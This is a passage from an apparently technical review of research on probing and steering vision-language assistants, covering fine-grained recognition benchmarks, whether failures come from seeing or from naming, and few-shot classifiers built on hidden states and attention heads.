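| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8.9 | 0.3 | 77.5 → 61.1 |

Shifting the hidden state had almost no effect in the shallowest layers and the largest effect between layers 8 and 16 in the smaller models, or 20 and 32 in the larger ones. Shifting it along the wrong axis, or shifting the state of an unrelated word, changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on both direction and position. With full answers, the shift lowered accuracy by 9 to 21 points in nine of the ten assistants.

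Wang and Xu conclude that a model can represent an object's location several layers before this information can affect the answer. The late effect is well supported for this task, but they take the early representation from earlier work and did not probe the layers themselves. In the earliest layers, little information from the image has reached the word for the object, so an average over photographs may contain hardly any information about the quadrant, and a shift there could fail for that reason. The timing also depends on the property, since the effect usually peaked four to eight layers earlier for colour than for location.

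A shift as large as the actual average difference between two quadrants (α = 1) changed at most about 5% of the answers in any assistant. The larger effects came from shifts five times that size. Direction patching therefore shows that the model's answer can depend on this direction, but it provides much less evidence about how strongly it does so for ordinary photographs. The effect at α = 1 may be weak partly because the visual tokens still show the object in its original place.

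When the prompt asked the model to think step by step, the shift changed almost no answers in eight of the ten assistants. It still favoured the right letter in InternVL3-8B, raising that letter's score by 0.42, compared with 1.85 under the letter-only instruction. The smaller increase was too little to change the model's choice, as with the guinea pig's ear number.

This result depends partly on when the scores were measured. Wang and Xu compared the scores of the four letters at the first word of the reply, but a model that reasons step by step doesn't write its letter until later. They also let three assistants write out their reasoning and repeated the test just before the letter, and the shift again raised the target's score. The shift also lowered the accuracy of full step-by-step answers by 13 to 16 points in three assistants that answered reasonably well without it. So the information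 does reach the answer, but later in the reply.

They also found that all ten assistants responded to the shift when the prompt told them to describe where they saw the object and then answer. They attribute this to the prompt's focus on visual evidence. But this prompt also told the models to answer with only the letter, and the step-by-step prompt did not. That instruction could account for much of the difference, because it makes a letter more likely as the next token.

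In several assistants, the information appeared to move to the end of the prompt. On another set of photographs, shifting the object's word in InternVL3-8B had its largest effect at layer 12 (11.2 points), and shifting the last position had its largest effect at layer 20 (45.5 points). This fits the route from the question's words to the last position that attention blocking had suggested for LLaVA.

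A change in the scores may not carry over to what the model writes. The shift had its largest effect on the next letter in DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B, but it didn't lower the accuracy of that model's full answers. Wang and Xu think the model's written answers depend on a route that their linear shift doesn't reach. A simpler possible explanation is that they shifted layer 16 for the full answers, although the effect under the letter-only instruction had peaked at layer 12.

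Location and colour are easier cases than species in two respects. The models answered by picking one of four letters, so they never had to produce an unfamiliar name. And the question mentioned the object, which gave the researchers a natural position to shift, whereas "What species is this?" has no word for the particular bird. Wang and Xu's shifts also pushed the models towards wrong answers. When a probe recognises a bird that the assistant misnames, a more useful experiment would strengthen the correct species in the hidden states and check whether the assistant then names it correctly.

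## When is the failure one of seeing rather than naming?

Strengthening the correct species in the hidden states can help only if those states represent that species. FG-BMK, a benchmark of fine-grained image tasks presented at ICLR in 2026 and extended that June, suggests that this varies by dataset. On images of aircraft taken from above, probes identify the type much more often than the assistants do, but on ordinary photographs of aircraft, the newer assistants choose the right name much more often than a probe does.

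### Two aircraft datasets with opposite gaps

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* introduces FG-BMK, which combines 1.01 million questions with 280,000 images from 13 existing datasets. The assistant has to pick an image's category from a list or say whether a given name is right. The researchers also train a linear probe on the assistant's visual features to sort the images into all the classes of the dataset. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy, then probe accuracy, in percent.

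| Assistant | FGVC Aircraft (100 classes) | Stanford Dogs (120 classes) | SkinCon, skin disease (48 classes) | MTARSI, aircraft from above (27 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.75 / 62.46 | 68.81 / 80.73 | 41.81 / 81.29 | 60.32 / 94.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.84 / 62.07 | 96.74 / 79.07 | 60.81 / 70.89 | 70.11 / 93.20 |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.29 / 55.65 | 96.28 / 77.29 | 66.51 / 72.48 | 71.34 / 96.03 |
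| InternVL3 | 85.48 / 45.42 | 92.02 / 73.90 | 60.81 / 69.72 | 64.11 / 88.71 |

On MTARSI, the probe on Qwen3-VL's features was right for 96.03% of the images, while Qwen3-VL itself chose the right name for 71.34%. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about 50%, Qwen3-VL scored 62.87%. On FGVC Aircraft, by contrast, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right name for 94.84% of the photographs, while the probe on its features was right for only 62.07%.

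The researchers conclude that in specialised domains, assistants can see the differences but can't connect them with the right concepts, because those concepts are scarce in the training data. In common domains such as aircraft photographs and dogs, they conclude that the visual features themselves are too weak. The evidence for a naming failure on MTARSI is good, but the evidence for weak features in aircraft photographs is much less convincing because the probe and the assistant were tested very differently.

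### How much easier were the questions?

The aircraft probe chose among 100 classes, so guessing would give 1% accuracy. The paper doesn't say how many options the assistants had. The only complete list of category options is in a sample question from the conference version of *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, and it has four genera of birds: auklet, cormorant, bunting and towhee. If the aircraft questions also had four options, guessing would give 25%.

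The reversal remains after correcting for guessing. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Qwen2.5-VL's answers would score 0.93 and the probe 0.62. But besides making guessing easier, a list of four names removes most of the aircraft that look like the right one.

A fairer test would give the probe the same options as the assistant, by comparing only its scores for the listed classes. This can't lower its accuracy, because a class with the highest score among all 100 also has the highest score among any four that include it. So the probe would score at least 62.07% on the assistant's questions.

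A simple model gives an idea of how much higher it might have scored. Suppose the probe's score for the right class varies from photograph to photograph around a value d, and its score for each wrong class varies around 0. If all the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the right class wins among K classes is

P(K) = ∫ φ(x − d) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ the probability of a value below x. A P(100) of 62.07% requires a d of about 2.8, and the same d gives a P(4) of about 94%. The table compares such estimates for all four assistants with their actual multiple-choice accuracy, in percent.

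| Assistant | Aircraft, probe estimate / answers | Dogs, probe estimate / answers | MTARSI, probe estimate / answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94 / 58.75 | 98 / 68.81 | 99 / 60.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94 / 94.84 | 98 / 96.74 | 99 / 70.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | 92 / 92.29 | 98 / 96.28 | 99 / 71.34 |
| InternVL3 | 89 / 85.48 | 97 / 92.02 | 98 / 64.11 |

For the two Qwen models, the reversal on aircraft and dogs disappears. The close match is partly luck, since the estimate assumes that the probe confuses the correct class with every wrong class equally often. Real probes mostly confuse similar classes, so the estimate is too high if the options were similar classes and probably too low if they were random aircraft. The estimate still shows that 62% accuracy among 100 classes and 95% among four can come from equally good features.

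Fano's inequality leads to the same conclusion without assuming anything about the scores. The probe's result implies that the features hold at least 3.2 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify one of 100 aircraft. If the questions had four options, the answers imply only that the features hold at least 1.6 of the 2 bits needed to identify the correct option.

LLaVA's probe was as accurate as Qwen2.5-VL's, but LLaVA's answers were 36 points less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL's, and even below the lowest score its probe could have had with the same options. Its failure on aircraft therefore looks like one of naming, even though the raw accuracies of its probe and its answers differ by only four points. On MTARSI, no assumption about the options is needed. The probe on Qwen3-VL's features would have scored at least 96.03% on the same questions, so the gap between probe and answers is at least 25 points.

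The choice of wrong options can matter as much as their number. InternVL3's accuracy on CUB's bird photographs was 99.76% when the options were broad classes such as birds and insects, 90.75% when they were genera, and 61.18% when they were species of the same genus. On these species questions, the probe was more accurate than the assistants' own answers for all three assistants with published results, by 35 points for LLaVA, 12 for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 for InternVL3. For datasets without a detailed taxonomy, the researchers could draw the wrong options from anywhere in the broader class. An assistant that can't tell a Boeing 737-300 from a 737-400 would usually get such a question right, because the alternatives would be very different aircraft.

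Multiple-choice options may also contain signals that a model can exploit to guess the answer, which makes accuracy an unreliable measure of ability (Liu, Li et al., *Beyond Multiple Choice*, 2025). Asking the assistants the aircraft questions without the photographs would show how much this contributed to their accuracy.

*African or European Swallow?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) tested 12 assistants on multiple-choice questions, using a CLIP model to choose wrong options that were hard to rule out. CLIP models still did far better than the assistants, although these options should have put the CLIP models at a greater disadvantage. Since assistants often take their vision encoders from such models, the result points to a poor connection between the encoder and the language model.

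Restricting the *FG-BMK* probes to the listed options would take little work, because SEU-VIPGroup's dataset page provides the question files, the class lists and example code for extracting features and training the probes.

### What the aircraft probe could have missed

The probes almost certainly used features from the vision encoder, not the language model. The project page of *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* describes the results as a comparison of "vision backbones", and for LLaVA the researchers compare the encoder's features before and after the projector. Since the assistant's answer depends on the image only through the encoder's output, Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers about aircraft must have come from information in that output, some of which the probe may have missed.

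Pooling is a likely reason. The researchers say only that they follow DINOv2's procedure, which uses the encoder's summary vector for the whole image, sometimes together with the average of the patch vectors. But the encoders of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL don't produce a summary vector, so the researchers probably averaged the patch vectors. Averaging blurs small details, and two versions of an airliner may differ only in a few windows or the shape of an engine. CLIP was trained to put the important information into its summary vector, which could have helped LLaVA's probe if the researchers used that vector.

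LLaVA provides direct evidence that these probes can miss information. After the researchers trained it on fine-grained labels, they asked it to name categories without any options:

| Dataset | Probe on LLaVA's encoder (%) | Answers after training, no options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 79.77 | 85.60 |
| Stanford Dogs | 81.24 | 86.49 |
| Stanford Cars | 87.57 | 90.55 |
| Food-101 | 94.27 | 95.25 |

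The assistant beat the probe on all four datasets while naming categories from memory. If the encoder stayed fixed during this training, as it does in LLaVA's standard recipe, its output must have contained more information about the categories than a linear classifier could extract.

Blurring the images is another way to test whether the same weak features limited both the probe and the answers. If they did, blur should lower the accuracy of both by similar amounts. On aircraft, the strongest blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 7 points for the probe, 14 for multiple-choice questions and 28 for yes-or-no questions. The answers must have relied on sharp details that contributed little to the probe's accuracy, perhaps including text painted on the aircraft. For InternVL3 on birds, blur lowered accuracy by 29 points for the probe and only 6 for multiple-choice questions. In this case the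 probe used details that the answers hardly depended on even when the image was sharp, as one would expect from a failure of naming.

The researchers may still be right that the encoders represent aircraft poorly. A specialised aircraft classifier reached 95.40% on FGVC Aircraft. The highest score in the paper's tables for a probe on a general model's features is 79.53%, and an assistant trained on the labels named 66.19% correctly without options. On birds, the best such probe was only 1.5 points below the specialised bird classifier. The aircraft photographs therefore contain information that general encoders either lose or represent in a form that these methods fail to use. This is better evidence of a failure of seeing than the reversed gap.

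### Driving scenes that differ in one detail

To keep probes from using shortcuts such as the background, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to create scenes that were identical except for one property. The properties were:

- Presence: whether there is a pedestrian or a traffic barrel ahead.
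- Count: whether there are zero, one, two, three or four of them.
- Spatial relationship: which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on.
- Orientation: whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is moving left or right.

The study placed the object at up to six distances, from 5 to 50 metres, and used 500 images for each version of a property at each distance. The probes were trained on images from some simulated towns and tested on images from another. The study covered five assistants with fewer than four billion parameters, because larger ones don't run on the hardware in vehicles. It included two variants of one assistant, one with extra training in spatial reasoning and the other with extra training in driving.

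Theodoridis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the encoder, after the projector, and at every layer of the language model. The probes detected an object's presence almost perfectly from the middle-to-late encoder layers, and it remained detectable to the end of the language model. Probes on averaged patches could not detect orientation at any stage in any of the assistants, including the one trained for driving.

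Averaging the patch vectors could explain the probe's failure, because a pedestrian facing left and one facing right may produce similar vectors in a different arrangement. The researchers split the image into left and right halves, averaged each separately and gave the probe both vectors. In some cases, especially at short distances, the probe could then read spatial properties. In those cases, the encoder had kept the information in the layout of the patches, which a single average discards. For the same reason, the low probe scores on aircraft may not mean that the encoder lost the information.

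The study classes a failure as perceptual when a linear probe can't read the relevant property from the assistant's activations, and as cognitive when a probe can read it but the assistant still gives the wrong answer. Both kinds occurred, even though the questions listed the possible answers and the assistants only had to reply with one word.

These categories are useful but don't quite match the distinction between seeing and naming. A perceptual failure in this sense can arise in the encoder, the projector or the language model, so it also includes cases where the encoder captured the property but a later stage lost it. A cognitive failure can include cases where the property never reached the position from which the model answers. At each layer of the language model, the researchers gave the probe the average of the visual tokens joined to the hidden state at the last position. The probe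 could therefore score well in the last layer using only the visual tokens, which no longer affect the answer at that point.

Distance made all the properties harder to read, and even the presence of an object became much less readable far away. The camera's geometry explains why. Its images are 1,920 pixels wide and cover 90 degrees, so a person 1.75 metres tall at a distance of D metres is about

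960 × 1.75 / D

pixels tall. That is 336 pixels at 5 metres and 34 at 50 metres. In many current assistants, one visual token covers a square about 30 pixels wide, so a distant pedestrian fills one or two of roughly 2,000 tokens. The pedestrian's share of the image is 100 times smaller at 50 metres than at 5, and so is its weight in the average.

The loss of readability with distance could therefore come from the encoder or from the averaging. A probe on the tokens that show the pedestrian would help separate these causes. Blocking or steering those tokens could then show whether the assistant uses them.

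The individual scores are also uncertain. For a property with two versions, the test at each distance used 100 images, so chance alone can easily move an accuracy of 90% by six points in either direction. Accuracy typically varied by about two points across ten training runs of each probe, but every run used the same test images, so that variation doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of images.

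A small bird in a wide landscape poses the same problem as a distant pedestrian. If an assistant names the species in a close-up but not in the wide shot, it must know the name. The failure in the wide shot is then more likely to be one of seeing or transmission than of naming, regardless of what a probe on averaged tokens can decode.

### The case against the encoder

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument that the encoder is the main limit. Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of images to which CLIP gives almost the same vector, although DINOv2 clearly separates them and people easily see the difference. Assistants, including those with CLIP encoders, often answered questions about these differences wrongly. Adding DINOv2's features to an assistant improved its answers.

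But two images with similar vectors can still be easy to separate, as the guinea pigs and hamsters were after the projector changed their nearest neighbours. CLIP's similarity score also uses only a single summary vector for each image, while LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors. So high CLIP similarity between two images is only a hint that the assistant can't see the difference.

FG-BMK supports part of the argument. On all 200 species of CUB, a probe on LLaVA's encoder reached 79.77%, while one on DINOv2 reached 91.64%. But EVA-CLIP, which also learned by matching images with text, reached 88.95%, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily lose the details that distinguish bird species. The researchers found that encoders trained to tell images apart did best, and those trained mainly to reconstruct images or generate text did worse. Encoder size mattered much less. Average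 accuracy rose by 0.6 points from the base version of DINOv2 to the large one, and by another 0.3 from the large version to the giant one.

Small pixel changes chosen to disrupt the features lowered EVA-CLIP's probe accuracy from 88.95% to 24.94% on birds and from 93.05% to 50.76% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday objects. For an encoder trained directly on ImageNet labels, accuracy on birds fell only from 88.83% to 73.85%. EVA-CLIP thus seems to distinguish bird species by features that a probe can read in ordinary photographs but that are easy to disturb.

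The projector causes a further, smaller loss of accuracy. Across five datasets, probes on LLaVA's projected features were on average 3.4 points less accurate than probes on the encoder's output. Birds lost the most (79.77% to 73.17%) and food the least (94.27% to 93.35%). The researchers suspected that the captions in LLaVA's first training stage were too general, for example describing a particular species as "a small brown bird". Retraining the projector with specific names recovered some of the loss, including 1.9 points on birds and 2.6 on dogs. After further training on fine-grained labels, the assistant with the retrained projector also answered slightly better, by 0.7 points on birds and 1.1 on dogs. Long general captions helped more on general tasks than on fine-grained ones.

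Later probing suggests that the encoder is mostly not at fault on the tasks tested. Theodoridis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues in which assistants did worse than their own encoders on several visual tasks, although the information was still accessible after the projector and in the language model. They also cite a 2025 study by Vompa and colleagues, in which a linear classifier on the assistants' activations usually did better than the assistants' own answers. Together with Zhang and colleagues' probes on ImageNet, these results suggest that the encoder is usually not the limit for common categories, but it could well be for small objects, orientation and perhaps aircraft variants.

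### Older and newer assistants

On aircraft and dogs, the newer assistants in FG-BMK answer much better than LLaVA-1.5, but their encoders don't score better on the probes. From LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen2.5-VL, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 36 points on aircraft and 28 on dogs, while probe accuracy changed by less than two points on each. InternVL3 also answered much better than LLaVA-1.5, although its probe accuracy was 17 points lower on aircraft. On birds, Qwen2.5-VL's probe accuracy was 6 points higher than LLaVA-1.5's, but its answer accuracy was 29 points higher. Most of the progress on these datasets seems to have come from connecting visual features with names rather than from making the features easier to classify with a linear probe.

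The assistants differ in their encoders, language models and training data, so this comparison can't show which change helped. If pooling suits CLIP's encoder better than the newer ones, the encoders may have improved in ways the probes didn't detect.

Progress was much smaller in specialised domains. On MTARSI, Qwen3-VL's answers scored 11 points higher than LLaVA-1.5's but only 1 point higher than Qwen2.5-VL's. On the yes-or-no questions, it scored 2 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL and 9 points lower than LLaVA. So newer models still show, for unusual categories, the readable features and poor answers that earlier work on LLaVA found for ordinary ones.

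Newer assistants also resist misleading text better. In one test, the question included a false hint, such as a remark that the bird seems to be a black-footed albatross. With the hint, LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy on aircraft fell from 58.75% to 4.35%, but Qwen2.5-VL's fell only from 94.84% to 82.12%. On yes-or-no questions, however, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy dropped from 89.56% to 51.37%. The photograph was the same with and without the hint, so these losses are not failures of seeing.

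Some recent models can also generate images, which allows a test in the other direction. The researchers asked three of them to draw named categories and used a linear probe to check whether the drawings showed the right one. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, on real photographs and then on the generated images.

| Dataset | BLIP3-o | UniWorld-V1 | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 85.79 → 65.29 | 86.02 → 64.89 | 82.43 → 36.59 |
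| FGVC Aircraft | 79.53 → 36.39 | 62.79 → 27.00 | 53.70 → 13.33 |
| Flowers102 | 99.62 → 85.49 | 99.33 → 81.07 | 98.95 → 65.82 |

(For BLIP3-o, the paper's text gives different figures from its table, with smaller drops. The numbers above are from the table.)

The researchers conclude that the models can separate the categories without having connected each name to the right appearance. The probe's lower accuracy on generated images fits this explanation, but it may also occur because those images look different from photographs. A model may also have learned what a Boeing 707 looks like but be unable to draw its engines accurately. A useful control would be to have the models redraw real photographs and run the probe on the copies.

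For closed models, researchers have only the answers, not the hidden states. FG-BMK includes OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all of them became less accurate as the categories became finer. From the older to the newer Gemini model, accuracy on questions about birds' colours rose from 47.22% to 61.18% and on patterns from 56.14% to 64.96%, while accuracy on shapes fell slightly, from 48.75% to 47.15%. These questions seem to test seeing more directly than naming a species does, but a model that chooses "buff" when the label is "brown" may still have seen the colour correctly.

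If a closed model picks the correct species from a list of close relatives much more often than chance, and can't do so without the photograph, its encoder must have kept some of the information that distinguishes them. Wrong answers are less informative because they don't show at which stage the model failed.

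## How can the unstated category be recovered in practice?

Someone who needs to know the species in a photograph can ignore the assistant's text and classify the image from the model's internal activations. Retraining on labelled images can also teach the assistant the missing names. Readouts such as the logit lens need no labels, but researchers have mostly shown that they work for common objects with one-token names. Most of the methods below leave the model unchanged and use 4 to 20 labelled photographs to learn each category.

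### Classifying the scores of the first token

Even when an assistant's answer begins with an uninformative word such as "The", the scores of the other candidate tokens depend on the image. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the whole list of scores. For ImageNet, they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP for a one-word label of the foreground object, and trained the classifiers on 16 photographs from each of the 1,000 categories.

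Their classifier was linear discriminant analysis. It assumes that the vectors of each category c scatter around their own average μ_c, with the same covariance Σ in every category. When all categories are equally common, a new vector x gets the score

s_c(x) = μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c

and the category with the highest score wins. Fitting it requires only averages and one matrix inversion.

This classifier is a linear probe on the last hidden state. Let U be the unembedding matrix and h the last hidden state after the model's final rescaling, so that the list of token scores is ℓ = Uh. For a probe with weights W and offsets b,

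Wℓ + b = (WU)h + b

so every linear probe on the scores is also a linear probe on h. The reverse holds if the columns of U are linearly independent. A matrix U⁺ with U⁺U = I then exists, and any probe Vh + b equals (VU⁺)ℓ + b. The 32,000 scores of LLaVA therefore contain exactly the information in the 4,096 numbers of h. A probe on the scores needs about 32 million weights for 1,000 categories instead of 4.1 million, but it can work where software exposes the scores and hides the hidden states.

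Zhao and colleagues' experiments on other tasks agree with the algebra. When they trained classifiers to detect unanswerable, harmful or deceptive questions, the last hidden state at the end of the prompt usually did about as well as the scores, and states from the middle layers did better. Log-probabilities, which differ from the scores only by a number that is the same for every token, did almost as well as the scores. Probabilities did much worse, probably because most of them are so close to zero that they barely affect a linear classifier's output.

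The table shows the results on ImageNet.

| Assistant | Its own answers (%) | Classifier on first-token scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.12 | 67.62 |
| InstructBLIP | 55.10 | 73.71 |

LLaVA's answers score far above the 22.8% that Zhang and colleagues measured. The baseline probably followed a more lenient procedure that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which the model answers a follow-up question such as "What type of dog is this?" and CLIP matches the reply to the nearest class name.

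CLIP reached 76.20% by comparing images with class names. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the assistants lose information needed for classification. Training on only 16 photographs per category explains the gap equally well, because Zhang and colleagues' probe on LLaVA's last layer reached 77.1% after training on 80 times as many. A classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors with the same 16 photographs per category would have been a better comparison.

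They also fine-tuned LLaVA with LoRA on the combined training data of six tasks, one of which was ImageNet. In a second version, they retrained LLaVA on a mix of this data and its original instruction examples. Both versions improved performance on every task, but the classifiers trained on the scores generally did better, except at predicting whether LLaVA's solutions to maths problems were correct. These results favour a probe when labels are scarce, whereas retraining the projector worked better with Zhang and colleagues' much larger training set.

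Finally, Zhao and colleagues used the three tests of whether an assistant should answer a question to check how much of the signal CLIP already contained. On the unanswerable-question test, a classifier on CLIP's image and text vectors was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the classifier on LLaVA's scores. For harmful requests, the figures were 87.1% and 90.1%. They conclude that most of the knowledge in LLaVA's scores comes from CLIP. But on the harmful requests, CLIP's text vector alone reached 89.8%, and LLaVA never receives that vector. The harmful-request result is better evidence for their other suspicion, that harmful questions in the dataset contain telltale phrases.

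### Letting a few attention heads vote

The last hidden state combines the output of hundreds of attention heads, and only some of them may separate the categories of interest. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, select such heads in three steps:

1. Run about 20 labelled examples of each category through the unchanged assistant and record every head's output at the last position of the prompt.
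2. For each head, average the outputs for each category. Assign every example to the category whose average is closest by cosine similarity, and keep the 20 heads that get the most examples right.
3. For a new image, let each of these heads vote for the category with the closest average. The category with the most votes wins.

The method uses about 2.6% of Qwen2-VL-7B's 784 attention heads. It has no weights to train, which is probably one reason it needs few examples.

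Mitra and colleagues tested two assistants on pet breeds, flowers, birds (CUB), satellite images of land use (EuroSAT) and ImageNet. Questions had four options, except on ImageNet, where they had 16. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | EuroSAT | Pets | Flowers | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, answers | 66.5 | 88.1 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 92.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, LoRA fine-tuning | 85.0 | 96.8 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
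| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, head votes | 86.7 | 97.0 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, answers | 54.7 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, LoRA fine-tuning | 72.9 | 98.4 | 97.1 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, head votes | 79.9 | 98.1 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 97.6 |
| CLIP, class names only | 64.0 | 88.1 | 92.8 | 97.8 | 96.1 |
| SigLIP, class names only | 63.9 | 98.3 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 97.6 |

The votes beat the assistants' own answers by 5 to 25 points, and they beat LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples in nine of ten cases. Putting four examples in the prompt instead lowered the answers' accuracy every time, in one case from 93.2% to 48.4%.

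The advantage over SigLIP is much smaller. On pets, birds and ImageNet, the votes and SigLIP are at most 1.4 points apart, even though SigLIP had no labelled photographs. The votes are far ahead on EuroSAT's satellite images, but Mitra and colleagues also gave SigLIP the same labelled photographs and assigned each new image to the closest category average. SigLIP then reached 88.2%, slightly above the 86.7% of LLaVA-OneVision's heads, so the votes' advantage there seems to come from the labelled examples rather than the language model.

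Choosing among four options is also an easy test. In the supplement to the paper's 2024 preprint, the wrong options for satellite images and pets are random picks from the other classes, and the prompt lists all four options. The paper calls the labels "Class 1" to "Class 4". If these refer to positions in the list, the heads may mostly reflect which option the model is about to choose, and the results would be weaker evidence that the method can recognise a species without a list.

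The supplement also tests the method's robustness on EuroSAT. When 5 of the 20 labels for each category were wrong, accuracy was 86.0%, almost unchanged, and when 10 were wrong it fell to 79.0%. Heads at the first position of the sequence, which cannot attend to the image, scored 24.9%, about the same as guessing.

### A more specific question helps the probe

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), whose *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* is a separate paper from their work on Decoder-as-a-Probe, ran a harder test. They used all the classes of 12 datasets, four labelled photographs per class and no list of names in the prompt.

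The researchers also changed how they chose heads. With so few examples, many heads classify all their own examples correctly, so accuracy cannot rank them. Instead, they fitted a discriminant analysis like the one on the first-token scores to each head, and ranked the heads by the average probability each gave to the right class. The final prediction averages the probabilities from the best 20 heads.

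On Qwen2-VL-7B, choosing heads this way gave an average accuracy of 82.4%, about 2.5 points higher than the voting method (80.0%) and an ordinary linear probe on the last position of the last layer (79.9%).

The wording of the question made a larger difference. The probe on the last position averaged 75.6% with the prompt "What object is in the image?" and 79.9% with a question specific to the dataset, such as "What breed is that dog?" Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 60.7% on aircraft and from 79.8% to 89.2% on cars, but fell by about two points on satellite images and traffic signs. Since the question can't affect the visual tokens, the specific wording must have led the last position to collect more useful details from them, or to keep those details in a form the probe could use.

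The same paper introduces a method that needs no photographs of the categories to be recognised. The researchers replace the image with a sentence such as "You are given an image of a boxer", record the outputs of 20 heads, and compare them with the same heads' outputs for the photograph. They choose these heads once, using labelled ImageNet images, and keep them for every dataset. With ten names to choose from, the method was right for 86.2% of the images using Qwen2-VL's heads, while the model's own answers were right for 76.1%. When the list included every class, the method averaged 64.5%, and it scored 47.1% on the 200 bird species. DFN, the CLIP-style encoder from which Alibaba built Qwen2-VL, averaged 69.2% and scored 78.0% on the birds, using only the class names.

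### Fine-tuning the layers where readability rises

Kawasaki and colleagues used probes to decide which layers of an assistant to train. The best probe often came from an intermediate layer, which would also be the better place to attach a classifier, although their yes-or-no tasks did not involve naming categories.

Probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose sharply at two points, which the researchers used to divide its 64 layers into a lower group (0–12), a middle group (13–43) and an upper group (44–63). They then trained one group, two neighbouring groups together, or two groups one after the other. In every version, they kept the encoder and projector fixed, updated the unembedding matrix, and made the same number of passes over the 75,000 to 100,000 questions per task. The table shows answer accuracy in percent.

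| Task | Before training | All layers | Middle only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 95.6 (middle, then lower) |
| Words in images | 54.4 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 74.7 (lower and middle together) |
| Document structure | 66.5 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 88.3 (lower, then middle) |
| Charts | 63.3 | 66.5 | 66.4 | 70.3 (lower, then middle) |

In Kawasaki and colleagues' table, training only the middle group of layers did slightly better than training all layers on two tasks and slightly worse on the other two, with less than half as many weights to adjust. These results don't support their claim that training intermediate layers consistently beats training all of them. The best combination differs from task to task, and its score is inflated because it was chosen from nine candidates by test score.

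For colours and shapes, training the middle group raised answer accuracy by 25 points but raised the best probe's accuracy by less than four, from 92.8% to 96.4%. Training therefore mostly taught the model to answer with information that a probe could already read. Training only the upper layers and the unembedding matrix changed answer accuracy by about a point at most, so adjusting only the end of the network was not enough to make the model use this information to answer correctly, at least with this amount of training.

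The gains were small on two ordinary document benchmarks. Training the middle and upper layers together raised the score from 0.938 to 0.949 on DocVQA and from 0.835 to 0.839 on InfographicVQA, where 1 means every answer matches the reference text. Training all the layers took over 50% longer and gave slightly lower scores, 0.947 and 0.834.

### When a probe on the encoder is enough

A classifier on the vision encoder alone runs much faster because it skips the language model. De Senneville and colleagues compared the options using four labelled photographs per class and no class names. The table shows accuracy in percent.

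| What the classifier reads | Average of 12 datasets | Aircraft | Cars | Birds | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN, the encoder behind Qwen2-VL | 75.9 | 40.0 | 85.6 | 66.9 | 80.8 |
| DINOv3, trained on images alone | 76.7 | 56.9 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, last position, specific question | 79.9 | 60.7 | 89.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 20 best heads | 82.4 | 62.2 | 89.8 | 72.0 | 78.8 |

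Qwen2-VL's heads beat DFN on every dataset except satellite images, and the difference is largest on aircraft. DFN is the encoder as it was before Alibaba trained Qwen2-VL, so some of the advantage may come from that training and not from the language model. Accuracy was much lower with a general question, which suggests that the language model's use of the question matters too. DINOv3 still beat the heads on birds by more than five points.

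Adding class names narrows the gap. When de Senneville and colleagues combined the names with the four photographs, the best method on DFN averaged 81.5% and the best head method averaged 83.0%. On birds, the encoder's best method led by 81.5% to 72.1%.

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, give a simple account of how much a name is worth. Suppose the image vectors of a category scatter around its true average with variance σ², and the vector of its name misses that average with variance τ². Weighting each piece of evidence by how precise it is gives the best estimate from n photographs:

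m = (n · x̄ + κ · t) / (n + κ), with κ = σ²/τ²

where x̄ is the average of the photographs and t the vector of the name. The name counts as much as κ photographs. For CLIP-style encoders, Bensaid and colleagues found values of four to eight. If κ is 4, the name contributes 80% of the estimate when there is one photograph and 20% when there are 16.

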